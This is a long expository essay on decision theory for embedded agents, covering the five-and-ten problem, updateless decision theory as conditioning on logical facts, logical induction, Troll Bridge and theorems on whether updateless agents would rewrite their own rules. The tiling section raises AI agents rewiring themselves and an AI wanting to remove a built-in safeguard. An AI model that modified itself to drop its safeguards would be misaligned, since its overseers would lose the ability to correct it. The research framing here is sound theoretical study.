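Taylor solves this by specifying the noise carefully. The agent consults a conditional oracle, an imaginary device that compares two conditional probabilities and outputs which is higher. In the five-and-ten problem, where getting $10 counts as winning and getting $5 as losing, the agent asks the oracle whether it is more likely to win given that it takes the $10 or given that it takes the $5, and follows the answer.

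The oracle's answer affects what the agent does, so it also affects the probabilities that the question is about. To handle this, Taylor allows the oracle to be random. A probability distribution over oracles is self-consistent if its answers are accurate about what programs do when they consult an oracle drawn from it. But if the agent never takes the $10, any answer about what happens when it does counts as accurate, so a self-consistent distribution can keep leading the agent to take the $5.

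Taylor therefore adds a further condition. A distribution is fully mixed if every possible oracle has some chance of being drawn. Roughly, an acceptable distribution must be a limit of fully mixed distributions, and its answers must be a limit of answers that are accurate about those distributions. In any fully mixed distribution, the agent has some chance of taking each bill. It always wins when it takes the $10 and never wins when it takes the $5. The accurate answer is therefore "the $10" for every fully mixed distribution, and the answer in the limit is the same, so the agent takes the $10. Taylor proves that an acceptable distribution exists for any finite set of programs. Game theorists use a similar test, called trembling-hand perfection, to rule out equilibria that would not hold if players occasionally made mistakes.

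This kind of noise also preserves the correlation in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs the agent's program. The agent and the predictor's copy consult the same randomly drawn oracle, so if an unlikely oracle makes the agent take one box, it makes the copy take one box too.

Taylor later described a flaw in a comment on the same post. Suppose an agent has two parts. The first can end the game with a utility of 0 or hand over to the second, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. The first should hand over and the second should choose 1. But a distribution where the first hands over and the second always chooses 1/2 is also acceptable. In the fully mixed distributions that converge to it, the second part occasionally chooses 1, and the first part may tend to end the game in just those cases. If it does so in 80% of them, choosing 1 has an expected utility of only 0.2. In the limit the first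 part never ends the game, but what Taylor calls an irrational threat to do so still keeps the second part from choosing 1.

A policy is a collection of such choices, so under the single-response rule one bad response can depend on another that never happens. Taylor suggests allowing questions with more than two possible answers, which would let the agent compare complete policies directly. This should work for the whole-policy rule when there are finitely many policies, because "hand over, then choose 1" is worth exactly 1 in every fully mixed distribution. Taylor leaves open whether the construction extends to infinitely many programs and whether it can be combined with a theory of logical uncertainty such as logical induction.

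### Doing what one has proved one won't do

A reader of Taylor's post suggested a more direct rule: the agent takes the $10 if it finds a proof that it won't. People who work on these agents call this "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent's formal system proves only true statements, the agent will never find such a proof, because it would then take the $10 and make the proved statement false. The agent therefore can't prove that taking the $10 is worthless by first proving that it will take the $5.

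But the agent might find a proof that the $10 is worthless before it finds a proof that it won't take the $10. The reader asked whether the second proof must always be shorter. Taylor doubted it, since it could be easy to prove that two events always occur together but hard to prove that neither ever occurs.

In an example from *Two issues with playing chicken with the universe*, an agent pictures the number on a bill just before taking that bill, and at no other time. Someone with scans of its brain might be able to prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving that it will take the $5. They could also prove that if it takes the $10, it will picture a 10 and not a 5. Supposing that it takes the $10 then leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows, including that the $10 is worthless. The rule doesn't apply, because nobody has yet proved which bill the agent will take. A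 perfect predictor's forecast could cause the same problem as the mental picture.

The example is less damaging than it seems. The two facts also imply, in one more step, that the agent won't take the $10. If the agent knows both facts and first checks for proofs that it won't take an action, it will find this one and take the $10, so one of the supposed facts was false. The rule fails only if the agent doesn't check far enough for such proofs before acting on its other proofs.

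Taylor raised a different problem for agents that use probabilities. Suppose an agent takes the $10 exactly when its probability of taking the $10 is zero. If the probability is zero, it takes the $10, so zero was wrong. If the probability is above zero, it doesn't take the $10, so the probability should have been zero. No probability is correct, just as neither "true" nor "false" correctly describes the sentence "this sentence is false". Agents that use proofs avoid this problem only because some true statements about them have no proof.

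The agent can apply the forced-act rule to single responses one at a time, but to apply it to whole policies, it must check every policy for a proof that it won't adopt that policy. This is already slow for a million policies and impossible for infinitely many. Even when the rule works, it only prevents the agent from being certain that it won't adopt a policy, and doesn't provide good estimates of what the other policies would lead to.

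### Not knowing one's own output

The agent may not need any artificial doubt, because it usually doesn't know what it will do until it has finished deliberating. Christiano points out in a later post that a complete causal diagram of a decision would include all the computation behind it, making the diagram far too large for the agent to reason about explicitly. He suggests that an evidential agent condition on making a decision after receiving certain inputs. According to a comment on the post, the agent can also condition on its algorithm's output, as Dai proposed. While the agent doesn't know that output, it can assign positive probabilities to statements about it without ever acting at random. If the predictor's forecast depends on the same algorithm, the agent can still treat its choice as evidence about the forecast.

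In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of learning agents with this kind of uncertainty. The agents predict their own actions and perceptions using a prior over whole universes that contain them. An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, and it cooperates with an identical copy in a prisoner's dilemma. If the prior gives the true universe a positive probability, the agents' predictions converge to the truth. Their behaviour then approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs.

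But this kind of learning corrects predictions about what actually happens, and doesn't necessarily correct an agent's beliefs about acts it never performs. The agent can still avoid the $10 because of an estimate it never tests. And as it learns to predict itself, the probabilities it assigns to its other acts may shrink towards zero.

An updateless agent, by contrast, keeps using a prior from before it worked out what it would do. Every response it considered possible then remains possible, so this remedy carries over well to single responses and to finite sets of policies. But bad estimates also stay in the prior. The agent could try the $10 bill once and keep taking it if that goes well, but it will adopt this policy only if its prior already gives the policy a high enough expected utility. If the prior assigns the first attempt a value of −$1,000 and the agent expects only a few more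 chances to choose, it will plan to take the $5 every time.

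## Whether updateless decision theory is conditioning on logical facts

A program can treat its own output as an uncertain mathematical fact until it finishes deliberating. Dai built updateless decision theory on this idea. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent considers statements of the form "my program S outputs Y on input X" and works out what each would imply about the programs that make up the world.

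These consequences can extend to programs that never call S. For example, if another routine always returns the first bit of whatever S would return, S's output determines that routine's output too.

Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short world program that takes the result of a coin toss as input. The agent starts with $100. On heads, the program calls S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S outputs "give". On tails, it runs a forecasting routine that examines S, and adds $10,000 if the routine predicts that S would output "give" on "heads". The agent ends up with:

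| S's output on "heads" | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give | $0 | $10,100 if the routine predicts "give", otherwise $100 |
| Refuse | $100 | $10,100 if the routine predicts "give", otherwise $100 |

The agent has to examine the forecasting routine and judge how accurate it is. Let r be the probability that the routine predicts "give" if S outputs "give", and f the probability that it predicts "give" if S outputs "refuse". As with the imperfect predictors considered earlier, the agent gives if r exceeds f by a large enough margin, here more than one percentage point. Dai left the "mathematical intuition" subroutine to supply r and f, and people still disagree about what "if" should mean in the definitions of r and f.

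### Two readings of "if"

On the evidential reading, r is an ordinary conditional probability:

r = p(the routine predicts "give" | S outputs "give" on "heads")

Under the prior p, logical facts, including the outputs of S and of the routine, are uncertain and correlated. UDT then uses conditional expected utility as usual, but conditions on a statement about a program instead of a statement about an act. The agent needs no theory of how one mathematical fact could cause another. Demski and colleagues leave explicit notions of time and causation out of their formal model because they associate UDT with a more evidentialist conception of decision theory. A commenter on *Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT* likewise considers UDT much closer to updateless EDT than to updateless CDT.

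Garrabrant goes further in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and staff of the funder Open Philanthropy. He separates three questions: whether an agent should identify with its algorithm or with one physical object, whether it should use conditionals or causal suppositions, and whether it should be updateless. He partly believes that an ideal reasoner would identify with its algorithm, use conditionals and be updateless. Because an ideal reasoner has the tickle defence, he thinks causal suppositions would give it the same answers in an uglier way. But no program is an ideal reasoner about itself, and Garrabrant warns that pretending to be one can be catastrophic. The tickle defence is also hard for an updateless agent to use, because it relies on an observation.

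On the rival reading, the agent supposes something that may be mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. If that function outputs "refuse", an agent that considers giving must suppose that it outputs "give", which is like supposing that 7 + 5 is 13. Philosophers call such a supposition counterpossible. In making it, the agent changes the function's output and whatever depends on that output, but leaves alone the facts that the output depends on. Conditioning doesn't separate these two groups of facts, so an agent that conditions on its output may also revise its opinion of the facts that the output depends on.

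Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under a counterpossible supposition, which they acknowledge is the main open question for their theory. He also asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent who gives when it faces this problem, which is an ordinary statement that might be true or false. An evidential agent could condition on that statement, just as the termite owner conditioned on a disposition.

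The advocates of functional decision theory are less committed to counterfactuals than their paper suggests. In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Rob Bensinger of MIRI says that they meant FDT to be neutral between counterfactuals and conditioning, and presented a counterfactual version because they expected philosophers to find it easier. Soares adds that he tried to make the formal definition general enough to allow conditioning, though he disagrees with Dai about which to use.

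### Programs that are similar but not identical

The readings differ on a case from *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma, and both try to follow UDT. Neither can compute exactly what UDT recommends, so each approximates it with its own shortcuts and amount of computing power. The approximations are different mathematical functions.

Under the earlier payoffs, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. When a counterfactual agent supposes that its own function outputs "cooperate", the other function's output stays the same. The agent then gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other agent does, so it defects.

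An evidential agent takes into account that both programs are trying to match the same ideal. Suppose it thinks the ideal recommendation is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect", and that each agent independently gets it right 90% of the time. The two then make the same choice with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and

E[u | I cooperate] = 0.82 × 2 = 1.64

E[u | I defect] = 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 3 = 1.36

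so the agent cooperates. It would defect if each agent's accuracy were below about 85%, so a vague resemblance isn't enough.

With these payoffs, a counterfactual agent cooperates if it thinks the two programs are more than 50% likely to be identical. But this confidence would rarely be justified, because there are many ways to approximate UDT and even a small difference makes two functions distinct. Each agent could instead reason as if it were running ideal UDT, which both approximations depend on. The essay argues that each agent would then expect the other to cooperate, and would defect to take advantage of that cooperation.

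A commenter replied that the essay takes the logical part of the causal diagram too seriously. People draw these diagrams for practical purposes, so an agent could draw one in which similar programs depend on a common fact. This may restore cooperation, but someone has to decide how similar two programs must be and how strongly the common fact influences each of them, whereas conditioning gets both from the prior. The essay claims only that conditioning is preferable for anyone who wants updateless agents to cooperate reliably with similar opponents.

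### Conditioning on one's own output in a logical inductor

To follow the evidential reading, an agent needs probabilities for statements about its own program. The logical inductor, an algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues, can supply these probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements.

Dutch book arguments for the laws of probability assume that the bookmaker knows only what the agent knows. But it is unclear what an agent "knows" in mathematics, where some consequences of its beliefs take a second to work out and others take a century. As Demski and colleagues explain, logical induction therefore requires only that nobody can easily exploit the agent, and it limits both the length of the bookmaker's strategy when written out and the computation that strategy uses.

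The inductor runs in stages, which we can call days. On day n it has a finite list of prices, written Pₙ. It keeps proving new statements, and traders who bet well become richer and gain more influence over the prices.

Suppose an agent faces a long series of similar problems. Let A(n) be its act in the nth problem and U(n) its payoff. Since the agent is a program, "A(n) = a" is a mathematical statement, and the market can price it. On day n, the agent calculates

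Eₙ[U(n) | A(n) = a]

for each act a and performs the act with the highest value. This calculation is part of the program that determines A(n), so the agent is conditioning on the result of a calculation it hasn't finished. There is no contradiction in that, because the market doesn't yet know the result. Its prices reflect what happened in earlier problems, in which the same program made similar choices.

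It matters which statement the agent conditions on. Demski's essay *CDT=EDT=UDT* applies this method to transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. An agent that first conditions on seeing a full box never takes both boxes after seeing a full one, so experience can't correct the market's estimate of what would happen if it did. If the market starts with a rich trader who bets that taking both is wonderful, the agent will take both boxes whenever it sees a full one, so the predictor will almost never show it one. If the rich trader bets that taking both is disastrous, the agent leaves the small box.

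Yet the market has the information the agent needs. It can compute whether the program outputs "take both" on the input "full", and learn that the predictor leaves the large box empty whenever it does. Dai's statement, "my program outputs Y on input X", would let the agent use that information. Demski hadn't found a learning algorithm that combined these pieces, and later stopped endorsing the essay's general direction.

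An agent can also do worse by thinking for too long. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor can run the inductor only up to some day before n. By day n, the agent has had time to work out the forecast. It is then certain of what is in the opaque box, so conditioning on its own choice doesn't change that belief, and it takes both boxes. The predictor can learn that such agents take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty. To avoid this, the agent must choose using its beliefs from before it worked out the forecast. But UDT needs one fixed prior, and a logical inductor supplies a different set of beliefs every day.

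### Choosing a policy from early beliefs

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes that the agent choose a policy early and use its later thinking only to carry it out. Let f(n) be much smaller than n, such as the logarithm of n. The agent runs the inductor to day f(n), chooses the policy π that maximises

E_f(n)[U | my policy is π]

and then runs the inductor on to day n and performs π(Pₙ). A policy here is a program that takes the whole list of later prices as input. It might use the market's final opinion about some digit, or ignore it.

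The market on day f(n) may not yet trade any statement that mentions the number n, because n is too large. The agent therefore asks what a policy would lead to in an unspecified problem for which f gives the same early day. It also adds policies to its list slowly enough for the market to learn to evaluate them, and occasionally picks a policy at random.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, this works if the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to work out the choice. The agent then has a reason to adopt a one-boxing policy. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident of one-boxing, the agent does slightly better by taking one box just over 95% of the time. With the usual payoffs, it then receives about $1,000,050 on average.

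The method also handles five-and-ten, XOR blackmail, and counterfactual mugging with a digit that is too hard to compute by day f(n). Another of Demski's examples is an agent whose creator checks its code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. Planting flowers is bad for the agent, but never having existed would be worse. If the agent chooses its policy before taking its own existence as given, it will plant them. If its early beliefs already include its own existence, planting flowers looks like a pure loss, as paying the driver does to a hitchhiker already in the city.

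Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. If f is the base-2 logarithm, the inductor has to run for about a million days before the agent can base its policy on the beliefs of day 20. A slow-growing f protects the agent from learning too much, but forces it to rely on immature beliefs for longer. Richard Ngo suggested letting a still earlier stage decide how to use the beliefs of day f(n). Soto replied that each extra stage protects the agent from one more kind of premature learning, but leaves the decision to a less informed stage.

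### Two agents that both want to choose first

Demski speculated that two agents of this kind might each cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma slightly more often than they expect the other to. If both do this, their rates of cooperation rise together. But if one player uses this policy, the other does best by defecting occasionally, so the arrangement isn't quite stable.

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski came to see coordination with other agents as a problem for the whole approach. An updateless agent does well against an updateful one because it chooses "before" the other, in the sense that the updateful agent takes the updateless agent's policy as given. In a game of Chicken, for example, an updateful driver who knows that an updateless driver will never swerve has to give way.

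Two updateless agents can't both choose first, though each wants to settle its policy before learning anything about the other's and have the other respond to it. Demski compares them to people trying to coordinate by writing down their decisions at the same time, without seeing what the others write. Choosing a whole policy is also harder than choosing an act, and the pressure to choose early leaves less time for it. In Chicken, never swerving is a good policy only if the other driver is unlikely to have the same policy, and neither driver has had a chance to learn how likely that is.

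Evidential reasoning can help an agent coordinate only if its early beliefs already treat its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents will cooperate, and logical induction guarantees almost nothing about those beliefs. An agent can coordinate with other instances of itself because they share a prior, but two separately designed agents may fail to coordinate. People's beliefs tend to agree because they have long experience of the same world, and an updateless agent sets such experience aside when it chooses.

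One reader defended UDT with a version that swerves in Chicken unless it can prove that the other driver will swerve. Another reader replied that he would drive straight at such an agent, because it would be clever enough to prove that he wouldn't swerve, and would then swerve itself. A less capable opponent can therefore exploit an agent that updates on what it proves.

Demski suspects that agents need to learn from repeated play, real or imagined, before they can coordinate. Even then, repeated games have many stable outcomes, some very bad for everyone. The essay still favours being updateless about ordinary facts such as coin tosses, but no longer about logical ones. Demski finds this division uncomfortable and doubts there is a clean line between the two kinds of uncertainty.

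### Troll Bridge

The best-known objection to logical conditioning comes from the mathematician Sam Eisenstat. *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story in which an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 for being on the bridge when it explodes, and 0 for wading through the stream instead.

In the first version, the agent uses proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so an agent that relied on one could prove that any act was best. Few people doubt that PA is consistent, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

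The agent looks for proofs of what each act leads to and performs the act with the highest payoff it can prove. If it finds nothing in favour of crossing, it wades. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". We can then argue, using only PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent would do this only if PA also proved a better payoff for crossing.
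3. Crossing can't have two different payoffs, so together these proofs imply that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove that too, by following the program step by step. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll then blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if PA proves C, C is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

The agent finds this proof and wades through the stream. *Troll Bridge* doesn't fault this choice, since the agent acts only on proofs and can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode looks wrong. An agent that can weigh risks should be able to do better. If it thinks its logic is faulty with probability q, crossing should be worth 10(1 − q) − 10q, so it should cross when q is below one half.

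But an evidential agent with probabilities doesn't cross either. Suppose it gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. To keep its conditional expectations defined, it also follows the rule of doing anything it is certain it won't do. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent can prove C, then E[u | cross] is −10, which is worse than wading. Only the rule could then make it cross, and the bridge would explode. A proof of C would therefore make C true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove C. It refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain the bridge would explode if it crossed.

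Troll Bridge is structured like the smoking gene problem. A hidden fault in the agent's logic would both make it cross and cause the explosion, so the agent avoids crossing, even though crossing can't cause the fault. A counterfactual agent can hold the soundness of its logic fixed while it considers crossing, and so weigh the risk properly. In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Demski gives Troll Bridge as the case that separates the two readings, since evidential agents fail and agents using FDT often succeed.

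The evidential agent can't solve this problem through experience. If it tries crossing at random, the troll can count random exploration as a dumb reason and blow up the bridge. An agent using logical induction might cross safely for years, until it finds the proof and stops. Choosing a policy from early beliefs only postpones this, because f(n) keeps growing. If the early stage needs 1,000 days to find the proof and f is the base-2 logarithm, the agent will cross until about problem number 2¹⁰⁰⁰. That may be long enough in practice, but an agent that thinks so briefly before choosing its policies will have poor beliefs about many other things.

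Demski had only sketched the proof for this version, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments. He asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth traded to make the agent cross. Demski replied that the trader would lose its influence at once if prices jump to 1 when a statement is proved, but conceded that the argument might fail if the market responds more gradually.

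Another reply is that the agent's reasoning is sane. To cross, it would have to prove that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. This is a fair defence of an agent that needs a proof before it crosses, but not of one that uses probabilities, which could cross as a calculated risk. *Troll Bridge* compares the agent's reasoning to that of a chess player who rejects a move because only a bad player would make it, and a bad player would go on to lose. The player should first work out where the move leads, without assuming that making it shows incompetence.

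We could drop the rule that makes the agent do whatever it is certain it won't do, but the rule is there to prevent the self-fulfilling proofs in five-and-ten, which are a much more common problem than trolls. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers letting the agent's beliefs follow its proofs less strictly, but looks for a solution in which the agent still gives probability 1 to everything it proves. It observes that an agent using any theory with separate counterfactuals, physical or logical, can easily cross the bridge. Such a theory must still explain where its counterfactuals come from. An agent built never to doubt that crossing yields 10 would cross even if it had excellent reasons not to.

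An agent that uses the wrong account of logical counterfactuals can also fail in Troll Bridge, so the problem doesn't count only against conditioning. Eisenstat devised it to refute a proposal to define logical counterfactuals by proof length, similar to the proposal for the digit of pi in counterfactual mugging. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the original version without the troll, in which one act yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the alternative yields 5.

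### Treating thought as observation

To be updateless about what it learns by thinking, an agent needs a way to describe its thoughts as observations. Demski and colleagues propose using the agent's entire list of beliefs as the observation, so that a policy assigns an act to every possible list. But a sentence that states all of the inductor's prices for a given day is much longer than any sentence the inductor prices that day, so the agent has no probability for it.

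Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian logical induction" fills this gap. It keeps the market's prices for short sentences, apart from some rounding, and chooses probabilities for the long ones, which the market hasn't priced, so that the agent trusts its future self. If the agent learned that tomorrow's list of prices would be Q, it would adopt the prices in Q today. Its present probability for any statement φ must then equal the average of the prices it might have tomorrow:

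p(φ) = Σ p(tomorrow's list is Q) × Q(φ)

The sum covers finitely many lists because of the rounding. Suppose an agent gives a 10% probability to some digit of pi being a 7 and expects to finish computing the digit overnight. It should then give a 10% probability to tomorrow's price being 1 and a 90% probability to its being 0. Tomorrow, its beliefs will change just as if it had conditioned on the new list. An agent can therefore choose a policy in advance for responding to its own future thoughts.

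However, the equation also has useless solutions. For example, it holds if the agent is certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, but then the agent has given probability zero to any change in its beliefs. Demski and colleagues conclude that the probabilities of long sentences need further constraints.

The agent also needs sensible conditional expectations for statements such as "if my beliefs are Q, my policy gives a", which are long sentences too. The paper suggests requiring the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values. Soto suggests that an agent confident of a general rule should be equally confident of its instances, however long they are. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions will make the single-response rule work for logical uncertainty, but they haven't proved it. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced a form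 of UDT, but they don't consider it very good.

### Where Dai stands

Dai favours conditioning. Soares said in the exchange with Open Philanthropy that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of causal diagrams for impossible suppositions, and hopes instead for an account based on conditioning a logically uncertain distribution. Soares recalls that this was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper. Dai has explained that he finds conditioning simpler and more elegant, knows of no compelling argument for the causal approach, and had specified UDT in evidential terms from the start. But he grants that evidential UDT has unsolved problems, and he supports people who want to investigate the causal version.

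Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists the choice between logical conditionals and counterfactuals as an open problem, and asks whether either would lead to reasonable decisions once defined. He also notes that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code, which lets it treat its correlation with other agents as a well-defined mathematical question. Humans can't do this, and Dai doesn't know how they should reason about such correlations.

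## Whether an updateless evidential agent would keep its own rule

An agent that can read its own source code may also be able to rewrite it. One of the main arguments for updateless choice is that an updateful agent would use this ability to stop being updateful. The hitchhiker in the desert knows that it won't pay once it reaches the city, so its expected loss is $990,000. If it could first rewrite itself to pay, and the driver could read the new code as accurately as the old, its expected loss would be $10,990. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,010 for the rewrite.

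A decision theory seems to fail by its own standard if it advises an agent to replace it. Researchers say that a rule "tiles" if an agent following it doesn't want to change it, because the rule then repeats through time as a tile repeats across a floor. Demski's research agenda, *Seeking Collaborators*, uses tiling as a severe test to rule out decision theories that otherwise look good. Tiling also matters in practice, because a safeguard built into an AI is of little use if the AI would want to remove it. *Coherent Care* adds that an agent is a collection of decisions that share a purpose, as the parts of an animal's body do, and that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. The hitchhiker's decisions in the desert and in the city conflict in this way.

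Updateful agents would change themselves, but that doesn't show that updateless agents wouldn't. In August 2024 Demski called it a conjecture that they wouldn't, and knew of no theorem on the question. Earlier work studied agents that act only on proofs. To trust a successor that uses the same formal system, such an agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving this. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that agents that use probabilities don't face this obstacle. Demski and colleagues built on that observation to prove three theorems about updateless agents.

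### Rewiring and its visible effects

In the model, some acts are self-modifying, which means they always succeed in fixing the agent's response to one or more other observations. Each of these acts has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot might solder its own circuits or only pretend to.

Any policy that includes rewiring has an "effective policy", which describes what the agent outwardly does. We construct it by replacing each self-modifying act with its double and writing the responses the act would have forced directly into the policy, repeating this until no rewiring is left. For example, if the hitchhiker's policy is to rewire itself in the desert so that it will pay, its effective policy is to fiddle harmlessly with its circuits and then pay.

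The theorem for the whole-policy rule needs one assumption, policy fairness, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Every policy that includes rewiring then has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewire itself, though it may be indifferent.

Some fairness assumption is unavoidable, because a world could fine every agent that leaves its code alone. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Which problems count as fair depends on the theory. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* counts a problem as fair for an updateless agent if the payoff depends only on how the agent would respond to each possible input, including inputs it never gets. For an updateful agent, the payoff may depend only on its response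 to what it actually observed. Counterfactual mugging is fair only by the updateless standard.

Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this theorem, because a whole-policy agent makes all its choices in one calculation and so never has to trust its later decisions. They want a theorem consistent with what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. The single-response rule allows for this kind of trust, because the agent chooses one response while still unsure of the others.

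### Trusting a response not yet chosen

A single-response agent sometimes has good reason to rewire itself. The earlier agent with the red and green buttons expected $4 from red and $2 from green because it doubted that its other press would be green. If it could also press green and rewire itself so that the other press is green too, it would choose that option, which is worth $10. A stability theorem for this rule has to exclude such cases.

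The simpler of the two proofs excludes them with an assumption called policy coordination. If some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each response in that policy, considered separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's response to the same observation. The button-presser violates this assumption because pressing green twice is worth $10 and pressing red twice is worth $5, but a single green press looks worse than a single red one.

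Policy coordination and policy fairness together imply that the agent never strictly prefers to rewire itself. Suppose it did on seeing o. By fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual policy. By coordination, the effective policy's response to o must then look at least as good as rewiring. That response is the harmless double, so the agent does not strictly prefer rewiring, which contradicts the assumption.

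Demski and colleagues object to their own proof that it assumes the agent thinks its decisions are good, and gets trust from that. The way the agent makes decisions plays almost no part. Their third theorem therefore has the agent reason about its own rule. The agent sees o and considers rewiring its response to a different observation, o′. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. *Limited self-modification.* Rewiring changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force the agent to rewire itself again.
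2. *Fine-grained fairness.* Rewiring oneself to do b at o′ has the same expected utility as performing the harmless double and having a policy that gives b at o′ anyway.
3. *Faith in joint argmax.* Some pair of responses to o and o′ is best. The agent expects at least as much from "at o′ I do whatever belongs to the best pair" as it does when it names that response outright.
4. *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the response that looks best at o′ on its own is the one that belongs to the best pair.
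5. *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it follows the single-response rule, though it needn't know what the rule will make it do.

The proof uses these assumptions in turn. By fine-grained fairness, rewiring is worth the same as a certain pair of ordinary responses, so it can't be worth more than the best pair. Faith in joint argmax lets the agent replace the named response to o′ with the description "whatever belongs to the best pair". By action coordination, this response is the one the single-response rule picks at o′. The agent already knows that it will follow this rule, so conditioning on it adds no information. The best pair is therefore worth the same as the best ordinary act at o, and rewiring is worth no more than that.

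The button-presser fails action coordination because red looks best on its own, but the best pair includes green. An earlier version of the proof used the cruder condition that learning the agent's response to one observation never changes which response is best at another.

### Knowing how good a move will be

Demski and colleagues admit that faith in joint argmax is a rather strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent doesn't need to predict its later response, but it must value that response as highly as if it could predict it.

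Suppose the agent calculates that the best response at o′ is worth $10, but thinks there is a 20% chance that its later self will miscalculate and pick a response worth nothing. It expects $10 if it wires in the answer now and $8 if it leaves the choice to its later self, so rewiring is sensible. The theorem's assumption rules this case out. The agent can be uncertain about what its later self will choose, but the theorem requires it to be certain that the choice will be good. Demski and colleagues call this requirement almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

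Demski and colleagues also worry that the assumptions refer to expectations about the agent's own expectations, so its probability distribution has to describe itself. Christiano and others proposed a consistent way to do this in 2013, but no real computer could carry it out. Demski and colleagues' other worry is that the limits on rewiring are severe. They expect to relax these limits a good deal, though not completely, because an agent that permanently changes infinitely many of its responses will never have seen all the consequences, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

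Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the separate class of self-modifying acts that always work. Instead, the agent assigns every act some chance of disrupting its computation. *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes this as an incremental improvement. In a set of working notes, Demski (2025) credits the idea to Garrabrant, who suggested letting instances of an updateless agent communicate.

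### A later self with different correlations

Fairness looks like the least controversial of these assumptions, but for an evidential agent it may be the hardest to justify. The difficulty comes from a case by Lukas Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*

Alice and Bob each build a machine, and the two machines then play a prisoner's dilemma in which each may pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build either a defector, which never pays, or an updateless evidential agent that uses her prior and her utilities. Bob has the same options, and Alice thinks he is equally likely to choose either. Under her prior, two updateless machines would almost certainly act alike, but her own choice of machine is no evidence about what Bob builds or how his machine will act. Nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice.

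| Alice's side | Bob built an updateless agent | Bob built a defector | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice builds an updateless agent, which pays | $9 | −$1 | $4 |
| Alice's updateless agent decides not to pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Alice builds a defector | $10 | $0 | $5 |

The updateless machine compares $4 for paying with $0 for not paying, so it would pay. Alice expects Bob's updateless machine, if there is one, to pay regardless of which machine she builds. She compares $4 for building an updateless machine with $5 for building a defector, so she builds the defector. If Bob reasons the same way, both get nothing, whereas two updateless machines would have earned them $9 each. Alice can see this, but by assumption, building a cooperative machine gives her no evidence that Bob will build one too. If the machines could identify which type they were playing against, building an updateless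 one would be much better.

Alice's side behaves the same way outwardly in the last two rows, keeping its dollar, but one row is worth $0 and the other $5. The values differ because a machine's decision not to pay is evidence about Bob's machine, while Alice's decision to build a defector isn't. If we treat building the defector as a way for Alice to rewire her later self, this difference is a failure of fine-grained fairness.

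Finnveden's original argument concerns an ordinary evidential parent, but in an exchange with Demski he extended it to updateless parents. The agent chooses whether to rewire and whether to pay in response to different observations, and the prior may correlate the two choices with different things. Evaluating whole policies doesn't help, because if a policy of building a defector is no evidence about Bob, that policy is worth $5 and still ranks highest.

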